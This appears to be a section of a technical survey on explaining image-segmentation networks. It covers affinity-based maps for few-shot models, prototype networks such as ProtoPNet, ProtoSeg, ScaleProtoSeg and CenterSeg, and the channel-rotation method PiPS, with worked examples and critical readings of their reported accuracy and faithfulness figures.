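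$$\alpha_i = \sum_j w_j \, \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{u \in R} \frac{e^{\sigma^{(j)}_{u,i}}}{\sum_k e^{\sigma^{(j)}_{u,k}}}, \qquad w_j = \frac{|f(\Sigma) - f(\Sigma_{-j})|}{\sum_k |f(\Sigma) - f(\Sigma_{-k})|}.$$

Here $f$ is the part of the model that follows the matching, $\Sigma$ is the full set of scores, and $\Sigma_{-j}$ is the same set with layer $j$ replaced by zeros. A layer is therefore treated as more important if removing it changes the output more. De Marinis and colleagues call this feature ablation.

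Suppose there are two support images with two locations each, and two layers. Zeroing layer 1 changes the output by 0.1 and zeroing layer 2 changes it by 0.3, so the weights are 0.25 and 0.75.

| Support location | Share at layer 1 | Share at layer 2 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1, cow's flank | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.275 |
| Image 1, grass | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| Image 2, cow's head | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.525 |
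| Image 2, road | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.100 |

The second image gets 62.5 percent of the total, most of it on the cow's head. A plain average of the two layers would give 0.35 for the flank and 0.45 for the head, which ranks them in the same order. In tests on real models, a plain average did about as well as the ablation weights, and a later revision of the paper uses the average throughout.

Removing the softmax made the explanation clearly worse for DCAMA, one of the models tested, which applies its own softmax when it matches. Removing it made no difference for DMTNet, whose matching scores are already normalised.

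Grass and road also receive shares in this example, although they lie outside the mask. The original paper describes three ways to treat such background. The unmasked variant leaves it as it is, the masked variant restricts the features to the marked object before matching, and the signed variant counts the background as negative. The choice matters when the background has contributed to an error. In one episode with a wrong segmentation, the model had found matches in a sink in the support image, and the sink appeared in the unmasked and signed maps but not in the masked one.

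### How well the maps rank the support pixels

De Marinis and colleagues test the maps by altering the support images without changing the query. For their main measure, mIoULoss, they keep only the highest-ranked 1 or 5 percent of support pixels and measure how many points of mIoU the model loses compared with using the full support images. A lower loss is better because it means the map found pixels that are nearly enough on their own for the model to segment the query as well as before.

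They compare Affinity Explainer with several alternatives. A random map gives a chance-level baseline. The noisy mask is the support mask with slight random noise added, so it ranks the object above the background but orders the pixels inside the object arbitrarily. LIME runs the model many times with random parts of the input switched off, then fits a linear model to the results. XRAI adds up gradient-based importance over image regions, and was the best of the gradient methods in seven of the eight settings below. The figures are losses at 1 percent of pixels, with the masked variant of Affinity Explainer.

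| Model and benchmark | Support images | Random | Noisy mask | LIME | XRAI | Affinity Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCAMA, COCO-20i | 1 | 33.79 | 27.07 | 27.27 | 29.65 | 17.63 |
| DCAMA, COCO-20i | 5 | 41.42 | 31.08 | 32.44 | 26.59 | 16.43 |
| DCAMA, Pascal-5i | 1 | 48.72 | 33.60 | 40.03 | 37.49 | 19.33 |
| DCAMA, Pascal-5i | 5 | 55.24 | 35.65 | 36.71 | 26.25 | 13.71 |
| DMTNet, COCO-20i | 1 | 23.53 | 16.20 | 14.84 | 14.83 | 10.09 |
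| DMTNet, COCO-20i | 5 | 24.93 | 20.69 | 19.20 | 16.48 | 9.95 |
| DMTNet, Pascal-5i | 1 | 35.79 | 31.02 | 22.95 | 20.56 | 16.49 |
| DMTNet, Pascal-5i | 5 | 33.89 | 33.24 | 23.46 | 20.03 | 12.78 |

Affinity Explainer has the lowest loss in every row. Figures are best compared only within a row, because a model that segments well with full support images can lose more. A plain gradient map (50.06), which the table omits, did slightly worse than random for DCAMA on Pascal-5i with one support image. The differences are smaller at 5 percent of pixels, and for DCAMA on COCO-20i with five images, XRAI (12.08) has a slightly lower loss than the masked variant (12.27), though not the unmasked one (8.85).

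The paper also reports two older measures that cover the whole range from no pixels to all of them. The insertion score is the model's average accuracy as pixels are restored in order of rank, and the deletion score is its average accuracy as they are removed in that order. A good ranking has a high insertion score and a low deletion score, so the gap between them should be large. For DCAMA on COCO-20i with five images, the gap is 37.26 for the masked variant, 15.73 for XRAI and 4.73 for LIME. But the noisy mask, which doesn't use the model, reaches 36.86. Knowing where the object is therefore accounts for nearly all of the masked variant's gap, and the results at 1 percent are much better evidence that the method ranks the pixels within the object well.

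In the main test, support images with 99 percent of their pixels altered look nothing like the images the models trained on. With random maps, DMTNet on COCO-20i lost 24.93 points when it kept 1 percent of the pixels and 31.88 when it kept 5 percent, so keeping more pixels made the result worse. Part of a good score may come from choosing pixels that a model can still process well in such unusual images.

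The test also measures accuracy against the annotators' mask, although the map is meant to explain the model's own prediction. If a sink caused the model's error, a faithful map should rank the sink's pixels highly, and keeping those pixels should reproduce the error, which would lower the map's score. Comparing the new output with the model's original output would avoid this problem.

A single case in the revised paper is more convincing on errors, because De Marinis and colleagues used the map to make a prediction about the model and then tested it. DCAMA had to segment an elephant but also marked several zebras. The map for the whole predicted region highlighted the face and back of the elephant in the support image, while the map for the true elephant region highlighted only the back. The elephant's face was hidden in the query image, so the face in the support image had nothing correct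 to match. When they restricted the support mask to the back and reran the model, some of the false zebra area disappeared and the elephant stayed. They also checked whether the error came from background elephants that the support mask had missed, but including them changed little.

### How far the matches explain the mask

According to the paper's title, these models are interpretable by design. That is close to the truth for whole support images. Running DCAMA with five support images takes 109 milliseconds, so leaving out each image in turn takes about half a second, roughly as long as Affinity Explainer needs for its map. This shows exactly what the model would have predicted without each image. The map adds detail within the images, but it is approximate because Affinity Explainer computes it from the matching scores and ignores how later layers transform them, except through the layer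 weights of the original version.

Those later layers matter more in some models than in others. In GF-SAM and Matcher, the matching only chooses points on the query image, and the decoder of SAM, the predecessor of SAM 2.1, draws the mask around them. In one GF-SAM episode, mIoU stayed near 0.15 as support pixels were restored, then jumped to 0.33, 0.43 and 0.55, because each new point added a whole region. On these two models, the noisy mask beat Affinity Explainer at 1 percent of pixels in seven of eight settings.

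The revised paper then tests the matching inside the models. At every query location, De Marinis and colleagues lowered the scores of the strongest matches within the support mask by four standard deviations. They did this for 1,000 episodes of Pascal-5i with one support image each. The table gives the share of its original mIoU that each model lost. INSID3, the only model in the table not yet mentioned, matches DINOv3 features and decides by a vote followed by clustering.

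| Model | Original mIoU | Top 1% of matches lowered | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCAMA | 64.5 | 1.5% | 9.3% | 31.0% | 57.7% |
| INSID3 | 60.7 | 10.5% | 35.8% | 56.5% | 82.5% |
| GF-SAM | 61.5 | 0.2% | 6.9% | 20.8% | 30.6% |
| Matcher | 53.6 | 2.8% | 17.2% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

De Marinis and colleagues conclude that the matching determines the segmentation in DCAMA and INSID3, while the decoder determines it in GF-SAM and Matcher. The last column supports this conclusion, but the other columns support it less clearly. Lowering the top 10 percent of matches hurt Matcher more than DCAMA, and lowering the top 25 percent hurt both almost equally.

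In the DCAMA row, the highest-ranked 1 percent of support pixels recovers much of the segmentation, yet weakening the strongest 1 percent of matches barely harms it. The two experiments rank slightly different things, but together they suggest that the support object contains a lot of interchangeable evidence. A bright spot on the cow's head then means that the head alone would have recovered much of the segmentation, but not that the model would have missed the cow without it.

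The line between models that are interpretable by design and models that aren't is also less firm than the title implies. The original paper put prototype-based few-shot models on the wrong side of it, because they never compute scores between pairs of locations. The revision shows that one can recover such scores exactly. If $\tilde{q}$ is the query vector and $\tilde{v}_s$ the vector at support location $s$, both scaled to length 1, and $m_s$ is the mask value there, then the similarity between the query and the prototype $P$ is

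$$\cos(\tilde{q}, P) = \frac{\sum_s m_s\,(\tilde{q} \cdot \tilde{v}_s)}{\left\lVert \sum_s m_s \tilde{v}_s \right\rVert}.$$

If the support vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the query is (0.6, 0.8), the two support locations contribute 0.42 and 0.57 to a similarity of 0.99. De Marinis and colleagues trained a prototype model on DCAMA's feature extractor and applied Affinity Explainer to it. On Pascal-5i with one support image, the loss at 1 percent of pixels was 21.84 for the prototype model and 20.22 for DCAMA itself under the revised method.

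None of these maps shows the influence of the images used to train the feature extractor. Those images determine which vectors lie close together, and so which support regions match. De Marinis and colleagues compare several models' maps for the same query and five support images. DMTNet's map has coarse blobs that extend past the object's edge, DCAMA's concentrates on a few small spots, and INSID3's follows the object's contours. De Marinis and colleagues attribute this progression partly to the different generations of feature extractor.

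The dense vote has the same gap. Sirko-Galouchenko and colleagues show cases in which DINOv2R and their adjusted version retrieve different neighbours for the same patch when only 40 annotated examples are available. The practice tasks on COCO photographs caused that difference, but a list of retrieved neighbours would include one of those photographs only if it was also in the memory.

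## Prototypes built into a segmentation network

A few-shot model gets its examples from the user, but a network can also store its own. These examples, called prototypes, are a few vectors per class, each identical to the vector of some training patch. The network computes every label from the distances between the prototypes and the vectors of the new image.

### ProtoPNet and the projection step

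Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues introduced the idea in 2019 with ProtoPNet, an image classifier that they tested on bird species. It has ten prototypes for each species and compares each one with every location of the feature map. It keeps only the highest similarity for each prototype, so a prototype for a red beak scores well if something close to that beak appears anywhere in the photograph. A last layer computes a weighted sum of these scores for each species, with weights that start at 1 for the species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others.

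Training adjusts the prototypes together with the rest of the network, so at first they don't correspond to any image. Near the end of training, a projection step replaces each prototype with the closest vector from the training images of its species. From then on, the network compares new birds with vectors of real image patches, which a reader can look at. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, call this step crucial to ProtoPNet's claim to be interpretable.

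### One score per location

ProtoPNet discards the position of each match, which a segmentation network needs. Sacha, Rymarczyk and colleagues (2023), in *ProtoSeg*, therefore drop the maximum and score every location $u$ separately. For a vector $z_u$ and a prototype $p_j$, they compute

$$s_j(u) = \log\frac{\lVert z_u - p_j\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z_u - p_j\rVert^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad g_c(u) = \sum_j w_{cj}\, s_j(u).$$

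The similarity $s_j$ is large when the two vectors are nearly equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps $s_j$ finite when the distance is 0. Interpolation then enlarges the grid of scores as usual.

Suppose a location has the vector (0.6, 0.8), the model has only two prototypes, and $\epsilon$ is 0.0001.

| Prototype | Vector | Squared distance | Similarity | Weight for "cow" | Weight for "horse" |
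|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow's flank | (0.9, 0.7) | 0.1 | 2.40 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Horse's neck | (1.4, 0.2) | 1.0 | 0.69 | −0.5 | 1 |

The score for "cow" is 2.40 − 0.35 = 2.05, and the score for "horse" is 0.69 − 1.20 = −0.51. A softmax turns these into a probability of 93 percent for "cow". The prototypes are part of the computation that produces the label, so removing the first one would change the scores to −0.35 and 0.69 and the label to "horse".

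The link between the flank prototype and its training patch does not show how much that patch influenced the network. The prototype began as a vector shaped by all the training images, and projection only moved it to the nearest patch. If someone retrained the network without the photograph containing that patch, it might learn a very similar vector, and projection might move that vector to a patch from a different cow.

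The negative weights look as if they complicate the explanation, since every horse patch counts against "cow". At their starting values, however, they make no difference to the result. If $P_c$ is the set of prototypes of class $c$, then

$$g_c = \sum_{j \in P_c} s_j - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \notin P_c} s_j = \frac{3}{2}\sum_{j \in P_c} s_j - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} s_j.$$

The last sum runs over all prototypes and is the same for every class, so it cancels when the network compares classes. A location gets the class whose own prototypes have the highest total similarity.

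### Projection, diversity and pruning

Sacha and colleagues build ProtoSeg on DeepLabv2, a standard segmentation network, and give each class ten prototypes of 64 numbers. Training has six steps:

1. Train the prototypes and the last part of the encoder, with everything else fixed.
2. Train the whole network except the weights $w_{cj}$.
3. Project each prototype onto the nearest training vector and delete duplicates.
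4. Tune the weights $w_{cj}$.
5. Prune the prototypes that are not specific to one class.
6. Tune the weights again.

The encoder has to stay fixed after step 3. Otherwise the vectors of the training patches would change and no longer equal the stored prototypes.

For Pascal VOC, Sacha and colleagues trained on 10,582 images but used only the original 1,464 for projection. The patch shown for each prototype is therefore the nearest one in about a seventh of the training images, but the model still uses that patch's vector.

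So far, nothing prevents all ten cow prototypes from settling on the same bit of hide. ProtoSeg discourages this with a diversity loss. For an image that contains a cow, each cow prototype $p_i$ gets a distribution $v_i$ over the cow's locations, which is the softmax of its squared distances to them. With $k$ prototypes in the class, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}} \sum_{i<j} e^{-D(v_i,\,v_j)}.$$

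Here $D$ is Jeffreys divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. The loss is 1 if all the distributions coincide and approaches 0 as they separate.

If a cow covers two locations and both of its prototypes have squared distances of 0 and 2 to them, the loss is 1. If the second prototype has distances of 2 and 0 instead, the distributions are (0.12, 0.88) and (0.88, 0.12), the divergence is 1.52, and the loss falls to 0.22. The formula gives a larger share to the location that matches worse, but separating the distributions still makes the prototypes match different locations.

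Sacha and colleagues measured the overlap between prototypes of the same class by computing the IoU between the top 5 percent of each prototype's similarity map. The diversity loss reduced this overlap from 48.16 to 26.59 percent on Pascal VOC and from 57.99 to 24.09 percent on Cityscapes. It also raised mIoU by 2.45 and 5.63 points, respectively. Among the cat prototypes, one responds to the nose, another to the rim of the mouth, and a third to the animal's outline.

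Projection did not reduce accuracy either, as mIoU on Pascal VOC rose from 68.24 to 72.00. Pruning then cut the number of prototypes from 201 to 133 and left mIoU almost unchanged. But pruning can remove too many of a single class's prototypes. In a later rerun of ProtoSeg, it left only one prototype specific to "aeroplane" and one specific to "rider".

### Several scales and groups

That rerun comes from *Multi-Scale Grouped Prototypes for Interpretable Semantic Segmentation* (Porta, Dalsasso and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a successor called ScaleProtoSeg. DeepLabv2 ends its encoder with four parallel filters that cover areas of different widths, and adds up their outputs. ScaleProtoSeg keeps the outputs separate and learns three prototypes per class for each, twelve per class in total. Prototypes at the smallest scale tend to respond to small parts and textures, and those at the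 largest scale to bigger areas.

After projection, ScaleProtoSeg combines the prototypes of each class into three groups. The score of group $n$ is a weighted geometric mean of similarities,

$$G_n(u) = \prod_j s_j(u)^{a_{nj}}, \qquad a_{nj} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j a_{nj} = 1.$$

A group scores highly only where all its prototypes match. With two prototypes of equal weight and similarities of 4 and 4, the group scores 4. With similarities of 4 and 0.04, it scores only 0.4, whereas an ordinary average would give 2.02. A penalty on the entropy of the weights concentrates them on a few prototypes, and a final step sets weights below 0.05 to zero. This leaves an average of 3.4 to 4.1 prototypes per group, depending on the dataset. For cars on Cityscapes, one group covers the lower part, one the top and one the main body.

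### What the prototypes cost in accuracy

Porta and colleagues compare both models with DeepLabv2 on the validation images of three datasets. The figures are mIoU in percent, and those for the two prototype models are averages over three runs.

| Model | Pascal VOC | Cityscapes | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2 | 77.69 | 71.40 | 34.00 |
| ProtoSeg | 71.98 | 67.54 | 29.67 |
| ScaleProtoSeg | 71.80 | 68.97 | 34.18 |

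Losses of nearly six points on Pascal VOC and four on Cityscapes are hard to reconcile with Sacha and colleagues' claim of "no significant decrease in performance". ScaleProtoSeg recovers some of the loss on Cityscapes and none on Pascal VOC. On ADE20K it leads the baseline by 0.18 points, which means little because Porta and colleagues took the baseline figure from another paper. On COCO-Stuff, a larger dataset that the table omits, ScaleProtoSeg reached 34.50 percent against 39.7 for DeepLabv2.

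The size of the loss is also uncertain because the models were pretrained differently. On Pascal VOC and Cityscapes, the DeepLabv2 encoder had been pretrained on COCO segmentation, while the prototype models in the table started from an encoder pretrained on ImageNet classification. ProtoSeg did much worse when it also started from COCO, scoring 67.98 percent on Pascal VOC and 55.35 percent on Cityscapes. Neither paper reports a score for DeepLabv2 with ImageNet pretraining alone. If its score were well below 77.69 percent, the loss from using prototypes would be smaller than the table suggests. One way to avoid the loss is to leave a finished network unchanged and derive prototypes from it afterwards, as *PiPS* does.

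### Do the prototypes stand for parts?

Porta and colleagues also score the explanations. Consistency measures how many prototypes respond to the same annotated part, such as a wheel, in different images. Stability measures how often they stay on that part despite slight noise added to the image. Sparsity, in the last column, is the number of prototypes whose weight for a class exceeds 0.005 in absolute value.

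| Dataset | Model | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) | Active prototypes per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | ProtoSeg | 35.05 | 73.45 | 157.67 |
| Pascal VOC | ScaleProtoSeg | 38.78 | 76.30 | 23.34 |
| Cityscapes | ProtoSeg | 34.48 | 27.00 | 134 |
| Cityscapes | ScaleProtoSeg | 31.11 | 32.54 | 12.91 |

Most of the drop in active prototypes probably concerns the negative weights that cancel. If ProtoSeg's weights had stayed at 1 and −0.5, their average size on Pascal VOC, which has 21 classes, would be (1 + 20 × 0.5)/21 = 0.524. Porta and colleagues measured 0.527, and the figures for the other two datasets agree just as closely. So the weights seem to have hardly moved, and the choice between two classes still depends mainly on their own prototypes. On Pascal VOC, ProtoSeg has about 7.5 of these per class and ScaleProtoSeg about 6.2, a much smaller difference than the one in the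 table.

The consistency scores are more troubling. In each model, roughly two thirds of the prototypes do not consistently match a single object part, and on Cityscapes ScaleProtoSeg scores worse than its predecessor. The part annotations cover only 16 classes of Pascal VOC and 5 of Cityscapes, so the scores could differ for the other classes. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar problem in PIP-Net, a prototype-based classifier in which one prototype can respond to several unrelated things, and proposes a method for splitting such prototypes into separate concepts.

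Inconsistent prototypes can still help a developer diagnose an error. In one Pascal VOC photograph, ScaleProtoSeg labelled a calf "sheep". The main cow prototypes corresponded either to a part hidden in the photograph or to the texture of the coat. The two strongest sheep groups both relied on the same small-scale prototype, which responds to woolly texture. Porta and colleagues suggest that a human expert could have the model unlearn this prototype. They don't report trying this, but the example identifies a specific component for a developer to change, which a heat map over the calf would not.

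### Aerial images without the loss

In *Center-guided Classifier for Semantic Segmentation of Remote Sensing Images*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) report that prototypes made segmentation more accurate. Roofs in aerial photographs vary widely in colour and shape, but an ordinary classifier has only one weight vector for all of them. Their classifier, CenterSeg, has several prototypes per class and gives each location the class of the nearest prototype. They used it in seven existing networks and tested each on three aerial datasets. mIoU rose in all 21 cases, by 0.6 to 4.2 points.

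The prototypes alone may not explain CenterSeg's improvement over an ordinary classifier. CenterSeg trains with two additional losses, which spread the prototypes apart and pull each location's vector towards the nearest prototype of the correct class. On the Vaihingen dataset, a network called ConvNeXt scored 82.87 percent with its ordinary classifier, 82.90 percent with CenterSeg without these losses, and 83.97 percent with CenterSeg and both losses.

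CenterSeg's prototypes also differ from ProtoSeg's in that each is a running average over many images and doesn't belong to any one of them. During training, the method cuts each feature map into patches and averages the vectors of each class within a patch. It assigns each average to one of the class's prototypes and moves that prototype a thousandth of the way towards it. This matters for explanation because the example closest to a prototype may have contributed almost nothing to it. For instance, a prototype that averages red and grey roofs could lie closest to a brown roof.

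Zhang and colleagues say that CenterSeg becomes interpretable "if the prototype is restricted to samples" from the training set, which amounts to projection. They don't report the restricted model's accuracy separately, and they support the claim that its prototypes are meaningful only with example pictures for three classes. Without the restriction, a displayed patch is only similar to what the model uses. The accuracy gains therefore don't yet show that a model can explain its labels through real training patches without losing accuracy.

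### Close vectors that do not look alike

Even an exact projection guarantees only that two vectors are close. But the reader sees two pictures and assumes the network matched them because of the features that make them look alike. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this assumption on ProtoPNet classifiers trained on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs.

They took correctly classified photographs in which a prototype matched the part it represents, such as a bird's head. They then searched for a faint change to the pixels, of at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, that would make the same prototype match a different place better. In one case the head prototype moved to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before. They counted an image as a success if any of its five best-matching prototypes could be moved this way, and ran the test on 200 images per network. They then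 repeated it on networks whose training included such altered images, a defence known as adversarial training.

| Encoder | Training | Accuracy (%) | Images with a moved match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | standard | 75.8 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial | 56.3 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-34 | standard | 79.6 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-34 | adversarial | 58.8 | 27.0 |

The defence partly works, but it lowers accuracy by about 20 points. One might reply that nobody alters photographs like this in ordinary use, and that such attacks fool most neural networks anyway.

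Their second experiment is harder to dismiss, because it involves only JPEG compression, which people barely notice in these images. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species and left the rest alone, as might happen if a dataset came from two sources. The ResNet-18 network was right 80.19 percent of the time when the test images were compressed in the same way, but only 44.75 percent of the time on the original test images. The similarity between a bird and its best prototype often fell sharply too. The network was identifying species partly by compression, but the explanation still showed two matching bird parts.

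Compressing random training images of all species largely solved this problem. The network then reached 76.32 percent on the original test images, about the same as a network trained without any compression, and its similarities became steadier. But a developer has to suspect compression before trying this, and its effect can't be seen in the prototypes.

### Evidence from outside the box

Even when two patches do look alike, the pixels that raised the similarity may lie elsewhere. ProtoPNet marks a match by drawing a box around the most similar tenth of the image. The vectors inside that box come from a deep layer, and their receptive fields extend well beyond it. The five researchers behind ProtoSeg took up this problem with a sixth colleague. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, call it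 spatial misalignment and measure it as follows:

1. Find the prototype with the highest similarity to the image and draw its box.
2. Change only the pixels outside the box, in whatever way lowers that similarity most.
3. Compare the match before and after.

If the box contained all the evidence, step 2 would have no effect. The benchmark reports the relative fall in similarity, so a drop from 4 to 1 counts as 0.75. It also reports how far the box moves, how many prototypes of other species overtake the original one, and how much accuracy changes.

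All four classifiers the team tested on birds showed some misalignment. ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable on every measure except the movement of the box. TesNet, which projects vectors onto prototypes instead of measuring distance as ProtoPNet does, was the least vulnerable. Because the test is designed to find the most damaging change, it shows that outside pixels can alter a match, but not how much they contributed to the match in the unaltered photograph.

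The team proposes two remedies. The first passes each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the matched area blacked out, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. This adds about 40 percent to the training time. The second covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. Together they improved the measures for all four classifiers, most of all for ProtoPNet. Both remedies train a different network that relies less on the surroundings, so they can't correct the boxes of a network already in use.

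This benchmark and the tests by Hoffmann and colleagues concern classifiers, and their numbers don't carry over to ProtoSeg or ScaleProtoSeg. Segmentation may offer some protection against moved matches. If a cow prototype came to match the road, the road's label could change and someone might notice. But if the match moved from the cow's head to its flank, the label map might not change.

Misalignment could well be worse in segmentation networks. DeepLabv2's filters are designed to gather information from a wide area, so even more of the evidence may lie outside the displayed patch. The first remedy would also be riskier, because a segmentation network may need the surroundings to distinguish similar surfaces. ScaleProtoSeg's separate scales roughly indicate how wide an area contributes to each prototype, but all four share an encoder whose receptive field is already large.

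## Prototypes extracted from a finished network

PiPS, a method from September 2026, avoids the special training of ProtoSeg and ScaleProtoSeg by finding prototypes among the channels of an already trained segmentation network. A channel is the set of values at one position in the feature vector, taken across the whole grid, so a feature map with 256 numbers per location has 256 channels. If a channel is high on wheels and low everywhere else, the training patches where it peaks can serve as its prototype.

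Few channels in an ordinary network respond to one recognisable thing. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025) give an example in *EPIC*, the forerunner of PiPS for image classifiers. When a network classifies a photograph of a blue jay, the training images that most strongly activate its channels look like a random selection. EPIC and PiPS therefore mix the existing channels into new ones that respond to more recognisable things, and adjust the classifier so that its output stays the same.

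### Rotating the channels

Write $x_u$ for the network's last feature vector at location $u$. PiPS then works as follows:

1. Freeze all the weights of the trained network.
2. Multiply every feature vector by an orthogonal matrix $M$, which gives $z_u = M x_u$. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors and leaves their lengths and the angles between them unchanged.
3. Multiply the weight vector of every class by the same matrix, which gives $w'_c = M w_c$.
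4. Train $M$ so that strongly active channels concentrate in small areas of the image.
5. For each new channel, find the training images in which it has a high and narrow peak. These are its exemplars.
6. For a new image, find where channels peak inside the predicted segment, and show those patches next to patches from the exemplars.

Steps 2 and 3 cancel exactly. Since $M$ is orthogonal, $M^\top M$ is the identity matrix, and the new score (or logit) for class $c$ is

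$$w'_c \cdot z_u + b_c = (M w_c)^\top (M x_u) + b_c = w_c^\top M^\top M x_u + b_c = w_c \cdot x_u + b_c.$$

This holds for every class at every location, so the enlarged score maps and the final labels are the same too. EPIC's proof has one more step, because a classifier averages its vectors over the image before scoring them. The average of the rotated vectors equals the rotated average, so the result still holds.

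Slightly earlier, *InfoDisent* (2024) rotated a frozen network's channels for image classification, but it also added a new classification head, which changes the predictions. In the comparison by Borycki and colleagues, a ResNet-50 scored 80.8 percent on ImageNet both on its own and with EPIC, and 67.8 percent with InfoDisent.

Rotating the feature vectors also leaves the distances between them unchanged, so a search for the nearest training regions returns the same list before and after the rotation. The prototypes of individual channels, however, can change completely.

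### Compact channels and their exemplars

Borycki and colleagues train EPIC's matrix to raise a quantity they call purity. They take the vector $p$ at the location where channel $k$ peaks and compute $p_k / \lVert p \rVert$, which is 1 if all the other channels are zero there. For the vector (3, 1), the purity of channel 1 is 3/3.16 = 0.95. Rotating the vector by 18 degrees gives (3.16, 0), which raises the purity to 1.

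PiPS adapts this to segmentation by ranking training images by the channel's peak activation divided by its entropy, which measures how widely the activation spreads over the image. The entropy is 0 when all the activation is at one location and highest when every location has an equal share. Suppose a channel has the values 8, 1, 1 and 0 at the four locations of one training image, and 9 at all four locations of another. If each location's share is its value divided by the total, the entropies are 0.64 and 1.39. The first image then scores 8/0.64 = 12.5 and the second 9/1.39 = 6.5, so the image with the narrow peak ranks higher. EPIC, which ranks images by the sum of the activations, would rank the second image higher, by 36 to 10.

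Every change to the matrix changes the activations, so the exemplars have to be found again during training. EPIC does this every two epochs and shrinks the set for each channel from 100 images to 5 over 20 epochs. For PiPS, the whole process takes about an hour on Pascal VOC with DeepLabv3, the successor to the network ProtoSeg uses.

The ranking favours images that make a channel appear to detect a single concept. A channel might respond to wheels in some photographs and to stretches of tarmac in others, but its exemplars would tend to show only the wheels. To detect this, a developer would have to look at a random sample of the places where the channel is active as well as the top-ranked ones.

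### One score, many decompositions

A small example shows how much freedom the rotation leaves. Suppose a location has the feature vector $x = (3, 1)$, the weights for "cow" are $w = (2, -1)$, and the offset is 0. The score is 6 − 1 = 5. A clockwise rotation by 45 degrees has the matrix

$$M = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The table compares the original channels with this rotation and with the 18-degree one that maximises purity.

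| Channels | Activations | Weights for "cow" | Contributions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 and 1 | 2 and −1 | 6 and −1 | 5 |
| Rotated by 18 degrees | 3.16 and 0 | 1.58 and −1.58 | 5 and 0 | 5 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 2.83 and −1.41 | 0.71 and −2.12 | 2 and 3 | 5 |

In the original network, channel 1 supports "cow" and channel 2 counts slightly against it. After the 18-degree rotation, channel 1 accounts for the whole score. After the 45-degree rotation, both channels support the label and channel 2 contributes more. At other angles, channel 1's contribution can range from −1.04 to 6.04. All of these explanations correctly account for the same score, so a method can preserve the prediction exactly and still explain it in very different ways.

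A real network allows a much wider choice of rotation. DeepLabv3, introduced in *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Chen, Papandreou and colleagues, 2017), feeds 256 channels to its final classifier, and rotations of 256 channels have 32,640 independent angles. PiPS chooses among these rotations by how compact the resulting channels are, which is reasonable if the aim is to show people small, recognisable patches. But nothing in the network favours one rotation at this layer, because the classifier uses only the complete weighted sum. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) also inserts an orthogonal matrix into a finished network, but looks for directions that are relevant to the prediction and lets one concept occupy several of them. The two methods could well divide a cow into different parts when applied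 to the same network.

### Which channels the reader sees

PiPS selects channels for display by their activation inside the predicted segment. As its developers describe it, the selection does not use the weights of the predicted class. In the last row of the table, this ranking would pick channel 1, which has an activation of 2.83 and contributes 2, and miss channel 2, which contributes 3.

EPIC ranks channels by activation times class weight, which is closer to what a reader wants to know. But it first sets negative activations to zero. In this example, channel 2 has a negative activation and a negative weight, so EPIC would give it a score of 0 and also put channel 1 first. Networks often remove negative values from their features, so negative activations may not exist until the rotation creates them.

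Reversing the sign of channel 2 solves EPIC's problem. The activations become 2.83 and 1.41, the weights become 0.71 and 2.12, and the contributions stay at 2 and 3. The matrix is still orthogonal, and EPIC now ranks channel 2 first, although ranking by activation still picks channel 1.

A channel's contribution to one class doesn't fully explain the label either, because the label depends on the difference between the class scores. Suppose that, with the sign reversed, the weights for "horse" are 0 and 2.12. "Horse" then gets 0 + 3 = 3 and "cow" gets 2 + 3 = 5. Channel 2 contributes most to the score for "cow", but it contributes just as much to "horse", so the label depends only on channel 1. Multiplying each activation by the difference between the two classes' weights shows why the label is "cow" and not "horse". PiPS already has all the numbers needed to compute this.

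Even when the explanation shows the right channel, the training patches displayed beside it play no part in the computation. PiPS searches for these exemplars after the network is finished, so deleting one changes only the displayed explanation, whereas deleting a prototype from ProtoSeg can change a label. The query patch and the training patch need only be similar along one channel. This is weaker than similarity between whole vectors, because the patches can differ in all 255 other channels.

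PiPS confines its query patches to the predicted segment so that the background stays out of the explanation. This helps a reader see which part of the bus a channel responds to, but it also hides any channel that supports the "bus" prediction by responding to the road beside it. This matters in practice for DeepLabv3, because one of its branches averages the features of the whole image and passes the result to every location, so the vector for a patch of wheel also carries information about the rest of the street. Adding this branch raised mIoU on the Pascal VOC validation images from 76.58 to 77.21 percent.

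### The accuracy figures

The PiPS paper reports 85.70 percent mIoU on Pascal VOC for DeepLabv3, both before and after the rotation. The proof guarantees that the two figures agree, so measuring them could only rule out rounding errors or mistakes in the code. Unless PiPS used a stronger version of the network, 85.70 is probably a previously published test score rather than a new measurement. The paper lists it as a validation score and credits the baseline to Chen and colleagues, who obtained 85.7 percent on the separate test images. Their best validation score was 82.70 percent, even with extra training on COCO and predictions averaged over several image sizes.

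PiPS scores almost 14 points higher than Porta and colleagues report for ProtoSeg and ScaleProtoSeg, whose prototypes are built in. But about 8 of those points come from the difference between the starting networks, not from prototypes, because both of those methods build on the older DeepLabv2.

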